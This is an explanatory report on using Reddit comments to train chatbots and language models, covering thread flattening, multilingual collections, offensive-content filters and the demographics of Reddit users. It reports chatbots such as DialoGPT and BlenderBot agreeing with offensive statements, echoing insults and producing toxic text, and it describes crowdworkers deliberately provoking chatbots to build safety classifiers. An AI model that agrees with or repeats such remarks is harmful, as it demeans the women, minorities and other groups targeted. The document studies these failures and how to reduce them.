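It is also unclear whether Reddit's translations get into the archives, and nobody seems to have published a check. The Keyword's *Reddit expands AI powered translations to 35 new countries* describes a feature that converts a post from its community's original language into the reader's. This suggests that Reddit stores the original and translates it for display, in which case a dump would contain only the original. Pushshift's format has one field for a comment's text and none for translations, but the format is older than the feature. A web crawler, which copies pages as they appear, could pick up a French translation and store it as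 if the post had been written in French.

Reddit's translation feature could affect the dumps even if they contain only original text. Reddit says the feature lets people contribute in their own language, so a French speaker who reads an English thread in translation may reply in French. Filtering with BlenderBot's subreddit list would not remove that reply.

### Collections that kept other languages

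Zhang, Shen and colleagues built a dialogue dataset in 46 languages from Reddit comments posted in 2020, including the text that English filters discard. Two classifiers had to agree on the language of a comment and of its parent. The researchers replaced links with a marker, whereas the English chatbot builders dropped comments that contained links. They capped each language at 12,000 pairs, and 26 of the 45 languages other than English reached the cap. Marathi had only 165 pairs.

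People then checked 100 conversations in each of ten languages. The language was correctly identified in 98% of the Korean conversations, 95% of the English ones and 85% of the Marathi ones, so some errors remained after two classifiers.

The same study tested whether DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on English Reddit, can learn to chat in other languages. The researchers used the new data to fine-tune DialoGPT and mT5, a general model trained on text in 101 languages but not on dialogue. mT5's replies were generally closer to the real ones than DialoGPT's, but less varied. Both models performed far worse than DialoGPT does in English.

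Much more text is available in German. For *A Corpus of German Reddit Exchanges (GeRedE)*, Blombach, Dykes and colleagues (2020) extracted the German text from a large Reddit dataset and got 6.8 million comments and 380,000 submissions from 2010 to 2018, or 270 million tokens. That is about 0.3% of the size of Dolma's Reddit portion. *Reddit Corpus Keyword Search (ReCKS)*, a search tool for linguists, covers only r/de and has about 41 million tokens from 2006 to 2023. If it includes all of r/de's comments, most of the German on Reddit is in other subreddits.

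Other collections draw on subreddits for particular countries or regions. CodeSwitch-Reddit searched 6.88 million posts from 71 country subreddits for mixed-language posts, leaving out countries where English is a national language. *IDIOLEX* (Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used Spanish and Arabic comments from regional subreddits, up to December 2024, to train a model to recognise differences in dialect and style. It used the subreddit as a rough guide to each writer's dialect, which avoided labelling millions of comments by hand.

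## How is a branching thread turned into training text?

Language models train on sequences of text, so a Reddit thread, which is a tree, has to be flattened first. This means deciding which messages share a sequence, in what order they come, and whether a message with several replies appears once or several times. Below, six methods are applied to the small thread from the first section, in which A and B reply to S, C and D reply to A, and E replies to C. Each message has 50 tokens, for a total of 300.

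| Method | Example | Sequences | Tokens | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every path from the submission to an unanswered comment | DialoGPT | 3 | 450 | nothing |
| Every comment with the messages above it | BlenderBot, PLATO-2 | 5 | 700 (450 context, 250 replies) | nothing |
| The longest chain only | OPT | 1 | 200 | B and D |
| Every message alone | Dolma | 6 | 300 | all context |
| The whole thread, indented | tested for Dolma | 1 | 300, plus indentation | nothing |
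| The whole thread, with tree attention | Falcon | 1 | 300 | nothing |

### Paths and pairs

For DialoGPT, Zhang and colleagues took every path from the submission down to a comment with no replies. The example thread has three such paths: S–A–C–E with 200 tokens, S–A–D with 150 and S–B with 100. S appears in all three and A in two, so the thread's 300 tokens become 450 tokens of training text.

One pass over a path trains the model on every reply in it. On S–A–C–E, DialoGPT learns to predict A from S, then C from S and A, then E from everything before it. The path S–A–D then trains it on A again. Before filtering, a comment is used once for every unanswered comment beneath it, so a comment with 200 unanswered comments beneath it would be used 200 times. A comment with no replies would be used once, regardless of its quality.

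BlenderBot and PLATO-2 don't have this imbalance, because each comment is the reply in exactly one pair. In the example, A and B have 50 tokens of context each, C and D have 100, and E has 150. That makes 450 tokens of context and 250 of replies. (It is a coincidence that the paths also come to 450.) If every message has *L* tokens, and *d* is a comment's number of levels below the submission, then

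$$\text{context tokens in pairs} = L \sum_{\text{all comments}} d$$

$$\text{tokens in paths} = L \sum_{\text{unanswered comments}} (d+1)$$

Splitting a deep thread into context-reply pairs repeats a lot of text. An unbranched chain of seven replies takes 400 tokens as a single path but 1,750 as pairs, of which 1,400 are context.

DialoGPT processes everything from left to right, so each token depends only on earlier ones. BlenderBot and PLATO-2 process the context in both directions, which helps them interpret it but makes this repetition necessary. A model that has already used the end of A to interpret its beginning can't learn to predict A in the same pass, so A needs a pair of its own.

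The small thread is quite typical. Roller and colleagues report 88.8 billion context tokens and 56.8 billion reply tokens for BlenderBot, or about 1.6 context tokens per reply token, compared with 1.8 in the example. Bao and colleagues report that PLATO-2's English pairs contain 2.78 messages on average, including the reply, so after filtering the average reply comes with fewer than two earlier messages. The example's pairs average 2.8 messages.

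### One chain, or no chain

For OPT, Zhang and colleagues at Meta kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread. In the example, this leaves S, A, C and E, or 200 tokens (150 if they didn't count the submission as part of the chain). On the real data, the rule cut the corpus by about 66%, twice the loss in the example, so real threads probably have more side branches.

Keeping one chain per thread avoids repetition, but a huge thread then contributes no more than a small one. The developers started from BlenderBot's collection, which stops at level seven, so a thread with 5,000 comments could supply at most seven of them. The rule probably also favours arguments, because two people who disagree can keep replying to each other, while a correct answer may get only a word of thanks.

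Dolma goes further and treats every message as a separate document. All 300 tokens stay and none appears twice, but a model trained this way never sees E next to the comment it answers. (In practice, Dolma's minimum lengths would remove all six messages, since 50 tokens is only about 200 characters.)

Soldaini and colleagues also tried two formats that keep comments together. For "partial threads", they joined comments into dialogues up to a maximum depth and left the submission as its own document. If each path becomes one dialogue, the example gives A–C–E, A–D and B, with S on its own, for a total of 350 tokens. For "full threads", they put the submission and all its comments in one document and used indentation to show depth, as in computer code:

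```
S
    A
        C
            E
        D
    B
```

This keeps everything and repeats nothing. But the text just before D is now E, and only the indentation shows that D answers A.

### Falcon's tree attention

Earlier models such as Google's LaMDA and PaLM trained on a sample of the paths in each tree. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) points out that sampling either repeats the early messages or leaves some paths out. The Falcon team avoided both problems by changing which parts of the text the model could use.

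Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. A mask sets which tokens it can draw on. Normally the mask allows every earlier token, but Falcon's follows the tree. The developers wrote each thread in depth-first order, which follows a branch to its end before going back for the next one. For the example, that order is S, A, C, E, D, B. The mask then allows only the messages above the current one in the tree:

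```
       S  A  C  E  D  B    positions
S      ●                   1–50
A      ●  ●                51–100
C      ●  ●  ●             101–150
E      ●  ●  ●  ●          151–200
D      ●  ●  ·  ·  ●       101–150
B      ●  ·  ·  ·  ·  ●    51–100
```

Each row shows which messages the model can use while predicting the message on the left. Within that message, it can use only the tokens before the one it is predicting.

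A model also needs a position number for each token. D's first token is the 201st in the sequence, but its position is 101, directly after A. C has the same positions as D, since both continue from A.

Falcon's published code builds the mask from these positions alone. A token can use an earlier token only if every token after the earlier one, up to and including the current token, has a higher position than the earlier one. D's tokens can't use C or E because D starts at position 101 and every token in C and E has a position of 101 or more. They can still use S and A, whose positions end at 100. This rule works only if depth is counted in tokens, because counting it in replies would give all the tokens in C the same depth, and none could use the others.

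The model therefore reads 300 tokens and trains on each comment once, with the same context as in a pair. (The first word of a comment needs some care. The token just before D in the sequence belongs to E, so the model has nothing suitable to predict D's first word from. A marker at the start of each comment solves this, and Falcon's vocabulary includes a comment marker.)

In theory, this is the best of the six methods, but there is hardly any evidence that it helps. Almazrouei and colleagues report only that they found no benefit for zero-shot performance (on tasks given without worked examples) in "cursory experiments". This remark may not refer to threads, because it comes straight after they describe also using masks to separate unrelated documents that shared a sequence. Conversations were only a small part of Falcon's data, so a small improvement in dialogue could easily have gone unnoticed.

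### Which format trains a better model?

The best evidence comes from Dolma, for which Soldaini and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on Reddit text in three candidate formats: separate documents, partial threads and full threads. Separate documents gave the best results on their tests, which included HellaSwag, multiple-choice questions about how an everyday situation is likely to continue.

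They suggest two explanations but tested neither. One is that the artificial formatting needed to join comments interferes with learning. The other is that joined threads bring in more short and repeated comments. A filter can easily drop "lol" when it is its own document, but removing it from the middle of a dialogue leaves the next reply without the comment it answers. If the second explanation is right, the result depends more on which comments were included than on how they were arranged, and threads of longer comments might do as well as separate documents.

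The models could also process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 40 messages at 50 tokens each. A longer thread has to be split, so its later parts start with replies to comments in an earlier part. Models with room for a whole thread might benefit more from the full format. Soldaini and colleagues warn that choices based on models of this size may not suit larger ones.

None of the tests involved conversation, which is the more serious problem for anyone building a chatbot. A model can answer a question about photosynthesis well without ever being trained on people's replies to each other.

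Conversations in training data may also help models on general tests. While preparing Falcon's web data, Almazrouei and colleagues searched for pages containing arguments, identified by words that link one point to the next, and conversations, identified by turns between users. Training on these pages significantly improved zero-shot performance, but the pages were too scarce to use. The researchers don't report separate results for the two, so the improvement may have come entirely from the arguments.

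### Several right answers to one message

Paths and pairs both put replies to the same message in separate examples, so the model isn't shown that A and B are alternative answers to S. If A is "yes" and B is "no", the model has to give some probability to both. A vague reply that would suit either case can become the most probable.

Bao and colleagues tried to deal with this in PLATO-2. They first trained a model the usual way, as if each context had only one reply. They then added a hidden variable with 20 possible values, each meant to represent a different kind of reply. During training, the model estimates the value from both the context and the real reply. To answer a user, it generates one candidate reply for each value, and a separate model picks the one that best fits the conversation.

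Crowdworkers compared the two stages on 50 conversations and found the later version more engaging in 16 and the earlier one in 3, with 31 ties. The later version also used the extra model to choose among its candidates, so the hidden variable may not account for all of the improvement.

Branches are also useful for testing because they supply several real replies to compare a chatbot's answer with, and a good answer can look nothing like any one of them. Zhang and colleagues tested DialoGPT on 2,208 Reddit contexts that each had at least six human replies. They used five as references and scored the sixth for a human comparison. On BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the references, DialoGPT's best version scored 6.05% and the human replies 3.13%.

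This doesn't mean DialoGPT wrote better replies than people. Training pushes a model towards the most likely answer, which tends to resemble several of the references a little, while the particular answer a person gives may resemble none of them.

### Who is speaking?

A chatbot talks to one person, but the chain S–A–C–E can have two to four authors. Suppose S's writer asks whether Paris is worth a visit, A's writer says they live there, C's writer warns about the rain, and E's writer says they have never been. If a model treats the chain as two people taking turns, A and E become contradictory statements by the same speaker. Training on many such chains could teach a chatbot that people often contradict what they said two turns earlier.

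DialoGPT's training text joins the turns without usernames. The archive records each comment's author, so developers could keep only the chains in which two people alternate. The filtering rules for DialoGPT, BlenderBot and PLATO-2 don't require this, perhaps because it would discard a lot of text. Developers could also replace each username with a neutral label such as "Person 3", which would show who said what without training the model on real names.

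Some comments also become hard to follow without names or labels. Reddit users often call the person who started a thread "OP", for "original poster". If OP answers a question further down, nothing in the flattened text identifies the comment as theirs.

It's hard to say how much harm this does. Zhang and colleagues tested OPT's largest model, with 175 billion parameters, on conversations between two strangers getting to know each other. They labelled the lines "Person 1" and "Person 2" in turn and gave no other instructions. Its perplexity was 10.8, close to the 10.2 of a BlenderBot model fine-tuned on conversations of this kind. The model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on Reddit alone scored 18.9. (They converted all three scores to GPT-2's tokens, so they differ from the BlenderBot figures in the first section.)

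OPT could therefore keep to a two-person conversation despite having trained on group discussions. But it was about 65 times larger than the Reddit-only model and had also trained on books, subtitles and web pages, so this doesn't show that mixing up speakers in the training text was harmless.

### Dialogues assembled from a post

Instead of following the reply links, one can rearrange a thread into a conversation that never took place. Huryn, Hutsell and Choi (2022) did this in *Automatic Generation of Large-scale Multi-turn Dialogues from Reddit* to create long conversations between two speakers. They split the post into sentences, which became Speaker 1's lines, and took Speaker 2's lines from the comments, usually by several different people.

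They developed the method in four steps, and two students judged whether each line in dialogues made from 50 posts was a normal thing to say next:

| Version | What it does | Lines judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | After each sentence of the post, adds the comment that a language model rates as most likely to follow | 39.1% |
| Flexible pieces | Can join sentences of the post into one turn, and can use up to three sentences of a comment instead of all of it | 51.1% |
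| Beam search | Keeps the two best partial dialogues at each step instead of one | 67.2% |
| Threading | Can also put a reply to the chosen comment before the post's next sentence, as Speaker 1's reaction | 75.4% |

Keeping four partial dialogues instead of two made the results worse, at 58.9%.

In the small thread, S could have at most two sentences, because the method needs at least as many comments as sentences. One possible dialogue starts with the first sentence of S, followed by A. Speaker 1 then says C and the second sentence of S, and Speaker 2 answers with B. The dialogue uses up to 200 tokens and can merge four people into two speakers. E cannot appear, because the method uses only comments on the post and direct replies to those comments.

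The resulting dialogue can be incoherent. In one published example, Speaker 1, a teenager, describes the death of a dog called Oscar. Speaker 2 says that it gets easier as the days go on, but a few lines later warns that "this" will deepen the grief and could start an unending cycle of sadness. The two lines seem to contradict each other, and it isn't clear what "this" refers to, presumably because the explanation was in another part of the comment. Speaker 1 carries on with Oscar's life story and never reacts to the advice, because the teenager wrote the post before anyone had answered it.

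The final collection contains 10,098 dialogues from ten subreddits, totaling 3.3 million tokens. Huryn and colleagues paid annotators to compare 570 of them with dialogues from three existing collections. The annotators found the Reddit dialogues more engaging than those in two of the collections but less engaging than those in the third, and slightly less natural than those in all three. The annotators often disagreed, so small differences mean little. Huryn and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the dialogues, so it is unknown whether they would make better training data than ordinary Reddit chains.

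### Links, pictures and long contexts

Many submissions link to a news article, a video or a picture and have only a title as text. Flattening keeps the title and comments but drops the linked content. Suppose a photograph is titled "My grandmother's kitchen, 1962" and the top comment asks about the green stove. Readers could see the stove, but a language model can't predict it from the title. The same problem arises when commenters argue about a passage in a linked article. Training on many such threads could encourage a chatbot to mention details that nobody has given it.

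Removing comments that contain links doesn't solve this, because the comment about the stove has no link in it. Restricting the data to submissions with text of their own would help, but would remove most discussion of news and pictures.

Limits on length also cut off context. Under BlenderBot's limit of 128 tokens, E would lose 22 of its 150 tokens of context. BlenderBot's replies average about 38 tokens. If earlier messages are similar in length, a comment at level seven has about 266 tokens above it, and the model gets less than half of them. If the oldest text is removed first, the cut starts with the submission, which contains the question that everyone is answering.

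DialoGPT's 200-word limit drops the whole example instead, so a long discussion can vanish altogether, while BlenderBot would keep its replies with shortened contexts.

### Keeping threads out of the test set

Developers set aside some data to test a model on text it hasn't trained on. Flattening makes this harder, because one thread becomes several examples that share messages. Suppose a developer sets aside a random 1% of all pairs for testing. If the pair with E as its reply lands in the test set, the chance that the thread's other four pairs all land there too is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, so the model has almost certainly trained on other parts of the same conversation. This will inflate its test score, because E probably shares names, facts and jokes with the rest of the thread.

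Splitting threads into paths makes the overlap between training and test data worse. If S–A–C–E is in the training data and S–A–D is in the test data, the model has already trained on A, one of the two comments it has to predict.

Roller and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the comments from each thread together when they split BlenderBot's data into 4,096 parts of roughly equal size. They set aside two parts, with about 360,000 comments each, for validation and testing. Bao and colleagues split PLATO-2's data by date instead, training on comments up to July 2019 and taking 200,000 later examples for validation. DialoGPT's 2,208 test contexts also came from a different period than its training data.

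Splitting the data by thread still allows text that users copy between threads, such as a reposted joke, to appear in both training and test data. Splitting by date has the same weakness, and can also divide a thread that was active on the cut-off date between the two sets. But a date split shows how well a model handles subjects that came up after its training data ends, which is closer to how people will use it.

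## How is offensive content filtered, and do models still learn it?

Developers filter offensive content out of Reddit data mainly by excluding whole subreddits, posts marked as adult, comments that contain certain words, and comments that a classifier scores as toxic. These filters remove much of the swearing, but chatbots trained on filtered data have still insulted people in ordinary words and agreed with offensive remarks. The filters also remove harmless writing, particularly writing by and about minorities.

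### Subreddits, posts and words

Here is what the datasets discussed earlier exclude as offensive:

| Dataset | Whole subreddits | Single posts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | many considered likely to be offensive | replies with a phrase on a large blocklist |
| Meena | no rule | messages that a commercial classifier flags |
| BlenderBot (reused for OPT) | no rule | no rule |
| PLATO-2 | quarantined ones | messages with offensive words |
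| Dolma | 26,123 banned or adult ones | posts labelled "over 18", and text that classifiers score as hateful or adult |

For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues built a blocklist by merging several lists of banned subreddits and adding any subreddit in which over 10% of posts were tagged NSFW ("not safe for work"), Reddit's label for adult content.

A subreddit list is the easiest of these filters to apply, because nobody has to score individual comments. It is also the least precise, because if 12% of a subreddit's posts have the tag, the filter removes the other 88% as well. People also put the tag on posts about injuries, surgery or abuse, so a support forum could exceed the 10% threshold without containing any pornography.

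The "over 18" label is more precise, but it depends on authors using it. They apply it to submissions, so developers have to look up a comment's thread to see whether it was labeled.

Dolma also drops comments with a score below 3, partly because low-scoring comments are more likely to stir up angry arguments. But the score reflects what a subreddit's readers like, so a racist joke can score highly in a subreddit where readers enjoy them.

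Word lists catch offensive comments wherever people post them, but they match words regardless of meaning. The list used for C4, a collection of web text, was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). It contains "sex" as well as slurs, and a single match excludes the whole page. A list like this would remove most advice about contraception from Reddit data.

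*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most pretraining still relies on simple rules, such as blocking certain web addresses and explicit profanity, which remove only a small amount of harmful content.

### What does a classifier's threshold do?

A toxicity classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and developers remove texts that score above a threshold. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 comments are offensive. A high threshold might remove 30 of them along with 10 harmless comments, while a lower one might remove 45 along with 95 harmless comments.

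Soldaini and colleagues trained two small classifiers for Dolma, one for hate and one for NSFW content, on a public set of labelled comments. They tried two thresholds on sentences from web pages. The filters removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the content at a threshold of 0.4, and 29.1% to 34.9% at 0.0004. The lower threshold therefore removed roughly another quarter of the text, which the classifiers had rated as probably harmless.

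Models trained with the stricter threshold generally did better on the tests, but the developers chose a threshold of 0.4 because the stricter filter would have left too little text. They applied the same content filters to Reddit, but these figures are for web pages, and the share removed from Reddit could be quite different.

Longpre and colleagues (2023), however, found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects (cited in Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*). The effect probably depends on what else a filter removes. A threshold of 0.0004, for example, may discard a lot of badly written text that isn't offensive.

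### Is it better to remove comments or people?

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook (2020) ran one of the few direct comparisons of offence filters on Reddit data, starting from BlenderBot's training set. One filter dropped a training example if a classifier flagged either the reply or its context, which left 70% of the data. The other dropped everything by any author with more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left 30%.

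They trained a model with 400 million parameters on each version, gave it Reddit conversations to continue, and used a classifier to check its replies:

| Training data | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 15.9% |
| Filtered by author | 11.1% |
| Filtered by comment | 5.8% |

Filtering by author removed more than twice as much text as the other filter and worked less well. The researchers concluded that many people who are usually civil sometimes write something toxic, which the author filter keeps. They didn't try both filters together. Neither filter made the model worse at predicting ordinary crowdsourced conversation.

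The advantage of filtering by comment disappeared after both models had a further round of training on polite crowdsourced conversations. The classifier then flagged 6.8% of replies from the model filtered by comment and 6.4% from the one filtered by author. (A classifier also tends to flatter a model whose training data a similar classifier has cleaned, so the 5.8% may be too low.)

Xu and colleagues also pointed out that people often abuse chatbots, and that a model trained on data with all abuse filtered out has no examples of good responses to it. BlenderBot-style models frequently copy their input, so they might respond to an insult by repeating it.

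Their alternative was to keep the offensive examples but replace each reply with an offer to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding. A 2.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way had only 0.9% of its replies to Reddit conversations flagged, but it changed the subject in 66% of them. It almost never changed the subject in ordinary friendly conversation.

### Offensive replies without offensive words

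The same study compared several models with real Reddit users. Each model replied to 2,000 Reddit conversations, and the researchers checked the replies with both a word list and a classifier:

| Who wrote the replies | Contain a listed word | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 8.8% | 16.5% |
| Model trained on Reddit alone | 4.9% | 19.3% |
| BlenderBot | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| DialoGPT | 0.1% | 21.4% |
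| GPT-2 | 5.7% | 8.0% |

DialoGPT almost never used a listed word, presumably because its developers had removed such words from the replies it learned from. Yet the classifier flagged 21.4% of its replies, a higher rate than for Reddit users. (The paper's text gives 19.9%, which is still higher.) The classifier makes mistakes. It flagged 3.9% of messages by crowdworkers who had been told to avoid toxic language, but false alarms at that rate wouldn't explain most of the 21.4%.

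The classifier flagged the fewest replies from GPT-2, which hadn't trained on Reddit comments.

Banning words when the model generates text has the same weakness as banning them in the training data, because replies can be offensive without containing those words. When Xu and colleagues stopped BlenderBot from producing any word on a list, the share of replies flagged by the classifier fell only from 10.0% to 9.1%.

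### Why agreement gets past the filters

Some of the worst replies are politely worded. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a person wrote that women belong in the home. BlenderBot replied "They sure do" and added that it wished it had more time to spend with them now that it was retired. Word lists and classifiers that check one message at a time can't catch this reply, because it contains no offensive words and is offensive only as an answer to the previous message.

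Filters that check the context catch slightly more offensive content. PLATO-2's filter removes any message with an offensive word and every reply beneath it, so it also removes an "I agree" posted under a slur. DialoGPT's filter checks only the reply, so it keeps the "I agree". Neither filter removes the exchange about women and the home, because neither message contains an offensive word.

When Zhang and colleagues released DialoGPT, they warned that it might agree with unethical or offensive statements. Two years later, in *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happened. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, half of them from subreddits known for offensive content. They chose 1,000 at random and the rest because a classifier rated the last comment offensive. DialoGPT and GPT-3 then each generated a reply to every thread.

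Five crowdworkers labelled each message as offensive or safe, and as agreeing with, disagreeing with or neutral towards each earlier message. A label counted if at least two of the five chose it. Reddit users agreed in 41.6% of their responses to offensive comments and in 12.9% of their responses to safe ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

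The crowdworkers often disagreed about whether a reply expressed agreement, but their combined labels closely matched those of a careful annotator on 40 threads. Reddit users showed a similar pattern in an automatic analysis of five million threads, where they were about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments as with inoffensive ones.

Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't reply to it, so most replies come from people who agree. If so, a model trained on Reddit learns from those who replied, who may be a small minority of the comment's readers. A filter that judges comments one at a time can't correct this, because the objections were never written.

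Many of the offensive replies in the 2,000 threads contained no profanity. Crowdworkers judged 179 of DialoGPT's replies offensive, and only six of those (3.35%) contained profanity, compared with 39.6% of GPT-3's offensive replies and 66.5% of those by Reddit users.

In a second test, two annotators judged replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment:

| Model | Offensive | Agrees | Disagrees |
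|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% |
| BlenderBot | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| DialoGPT after fine-tuning on safe, neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% |

BlenderBot was the least offensive of the three but agreed most often, with openings such as "I know right?" It had been fine-tuned on conversations in which crowdworkers got to know each other and sympathised with each other's problems. Agreeing is usually friendly in such conversations, so this training may have made the model more likely to agree.

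Reddit users' agreement rate isn't directly comparable with these figures, because it comes from different threads that were labelled differently. The researchers also ran an automatic classifier that tends to miss agreement. On sets of 500 offensive threads, it found agreement in 13.8% of DialoGPT's replies, 21.0% of Reddit users' and 24.2% of BlenderBot's.

Fine-tuning on neutral replies helped, but DialoGPT still agreed with about one offensive comment in six. Agreement is also hard to detect automatically. Baheti and colleagues' best classifier had an F1 score of only about 0.4 for replies that agree with the previous message, so using it to clean billions of comments would remove many good replies and miss many bad ones.

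*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) treats replies that are unsafe only in context as a separate category. Its dataset of these replies excludes any that a single-message classifier scored above 0.3 for toxicity, so it consists of replies that such a classifier misses.

Showing a classifier the whole conversation helps only a little. Xu and colleagues paid people to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive, and trained classifiers on the results. A classifier that read only the last message reached an F1 score of 78.3, and one that also read the earlier messages reached 80.8. Classifiers without this training data scored about 61, so most of the improvement came from the examples of people trying to trick a chatbot. When used as a safety check on BlenderBot's conversations, the better classifier raised the share of acceptable replies to provocation from 55.0% to 94.4%.

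### OPT and unfiltered Reddit

A model trained without an offence filter can produce more toxic text than other models, as OPT did. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, had the largest OPT model continue each of 10,000 sentence openings 25 times. The continuations were more toxic than those of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. All three models produced more toxic text when the openings were more toxic.

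OPT was also better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech. When given a few examples and asked to classify text as racist, sexist or neither, OPT had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for GPT-3.

The developers suspected that both results came from "unmoderated social media" text in the training data, which made the model more familiar with toxic language. This is plausible, but they didn't train a version of OPT without Reddit to check. They also thought safety controls in OpenAI's service might have lowered GPT-3's detection score. "Unmoderated" isn't quite accurate, because subreddits have moderators. The BlenderBot rules had already dropped the comments that moderators removed, but left in those that moderators tolerated.

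In tests of dialogue safety, 56.7% of OPT's replies to unsafe messages were unsafe. The figure was 45.0% for a smaller model trained on Reddit alone and 25.0% for BlenderBot. BlenderBot's pretraining data had no filter for offensive content either, so its fine-tuning on polite conversations probably explains much of the difference.

### Can keeping toxic text make a model safer?

DialoGPT, BlenderBot and OPT date from 2019 to 2022, and the figures above describe them with little or no safety training. Developers now train models extensively after pretraining to refuse harmful requests, disagree politely and avoid abuse, so the main question is now how easily this later training can fix the toxicity a model learns in pretraining.

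Li and colleagues tested this with models of about one billion parameters. They trained them on clean web text plus increasing amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with more toxic text didn't have less of anything else. Then they applied several methods of reducing toxicity. The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100, as scored by a widely used classifier called Perspective:

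| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic at first but less toxic after every treatment. Steering made the biggest difference. This method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the model away from the toxic side as it writes.

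This works best if the toxic direction doesn't overlap with directions that represent other things. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature *i* as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each *v* is the direction for one feature, scaled to length 1. Pushing along *v* affects nothing else when *E* is 0, but also disturbs some unrelated ability when *E* is near 1. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They think the same happens with toxicity. As evidence, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the larger model's activity slightly more accurately when that model had trained on 4chan.

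Steering made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. For the model trained on 10% 4chan text, weak steering raised perplexity only from about 13.7 to 14.2, but strong steering raised it to about 25. Steering was less effective when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

The result may not carry over to Reddit. The researchers chose 4chan because it is almost entirely toxic, while Reddit's offensive comments are mixed in with ordinary ones. Reddit makes up about 3% of Dolma, and Xu and colleagues' filter flagged 30% of BlenderBot's Reddit examples, so leaving Reddit unfiltered would make only about 1% of Dolma's text offensive, well below the 10% that worked best. The training data for a chatbot trained on Reddit alone could easily exceed 10%. Perspective also doesn't measure whether a text agrees with an offensive message, so the experiment doesn't show whether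 toxic pretraining makes models less likely to agree with such messages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give a reason to keep filtering. They removed medical text from pretraining data as a test case and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. They could still train the filtered models to behave well when medical subjects came up. If toxicity works the same way, developers don't need to keep toxic text just to make later training possible. But toxicity may work differently, because it is partly a matter of tone, while medicine is mostly a body of knowledge.

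Developers often combine data filtering with safety training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered NSFW content out of the pretraining data. They then trained a separate version for safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final model.

### Whose writing do the filters remove?

The main objection to offence filters is that they wrongly flag text as abusive because of how some people write or what they write about. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that C4's word list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. The list includes a spelling of a racial slur that many Black Americans use among themselves in a friendly way, and its ban on the word "sex" excludes many discussions of sexual orientation.

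Classifiers can learn the same mistakes from their training data. If many of the comments labelled toxic use "gay" as an insult, a classifier may treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity and flag a teenager's post about coming out. Language classifiers also have trouble with dialect, as described earlier, so either filter could wrongly remove a comment in African American English.

Detoxifying a model after training can do similar damage. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested detoxified models on text in different dialects and text that mentioned different groups. By both automatic measures and human judgment, detoxification made the models worse at continuing African American English and text that mentioned minorities. The researchers traced this to false associations in the data used to define toxicity.

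Defenders of filtering can answer that unfiltered data harms many of the same people. In Baheti and colleagues' threads, Reddit users' offensive replies were often aimed at women, LGBTQ people and religious groups. The Facebook study also cites work by Liu and colleagues from 2019, who found that dialogue models gave more offensive replies when people wrote to them in African American English. A Black user of an unfiltered chatbot could therefore get worse treatment than a white one. (Stereotypes about groups are a related problem, which the section on bias covers.)

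The Facebook study describes several attempts to improve filters, including telling the people who label comments the writer's likely dialect, and adding harmless examples that mention minorities to the training data. Filtering smaller units would also help. Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. On Reddit, this could mean removing one insult instead of a whole comment, although a reply with missing words is poor training text for a chatbot.

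Li and colleagues' approach of keeping the text and reducing toxicity later would avoid deleting anyone's writing from the pretraining data. But in their 2021 detoxification study, Berkeley researchers found harm at that later stage. Li and colleagues found that steering did little damage to a model's predictions on general web text. That text is mostly standard English, so their results don't show whether a steered model would still write African American English as well as before.

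## Who writes on Reddit, and about what?

Filters can only select from the comments people write on Reddit. In the mid-2010s, about seven in ten of Reddit's American users were men, and more than half were under 30. In the newest survey, there are almost as many women as men. But surveys cover all users, while a small minority writes most of the text. Filters then change which of that minority's topics end up in a training set.

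### Who uses Reddit now?

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026, and 25% said they ever use Reddit. The share varies a great deal between groups:

| | Share who use Reddit |
|---|---|
| Sex | men 27%, women 23% |
| Age | 18–29: 40%; 30–49: 35%; 50–64: 18%; 65 and over: 6% |
| Education | high school or less 12%, some college 27%, college graduates 36% |
| Ethnicity | White 25%, Black 26%, Hispanic 19%, Asian 43% |
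| Party | Republicans and leaners 20%, Democrats and leaners 32% |

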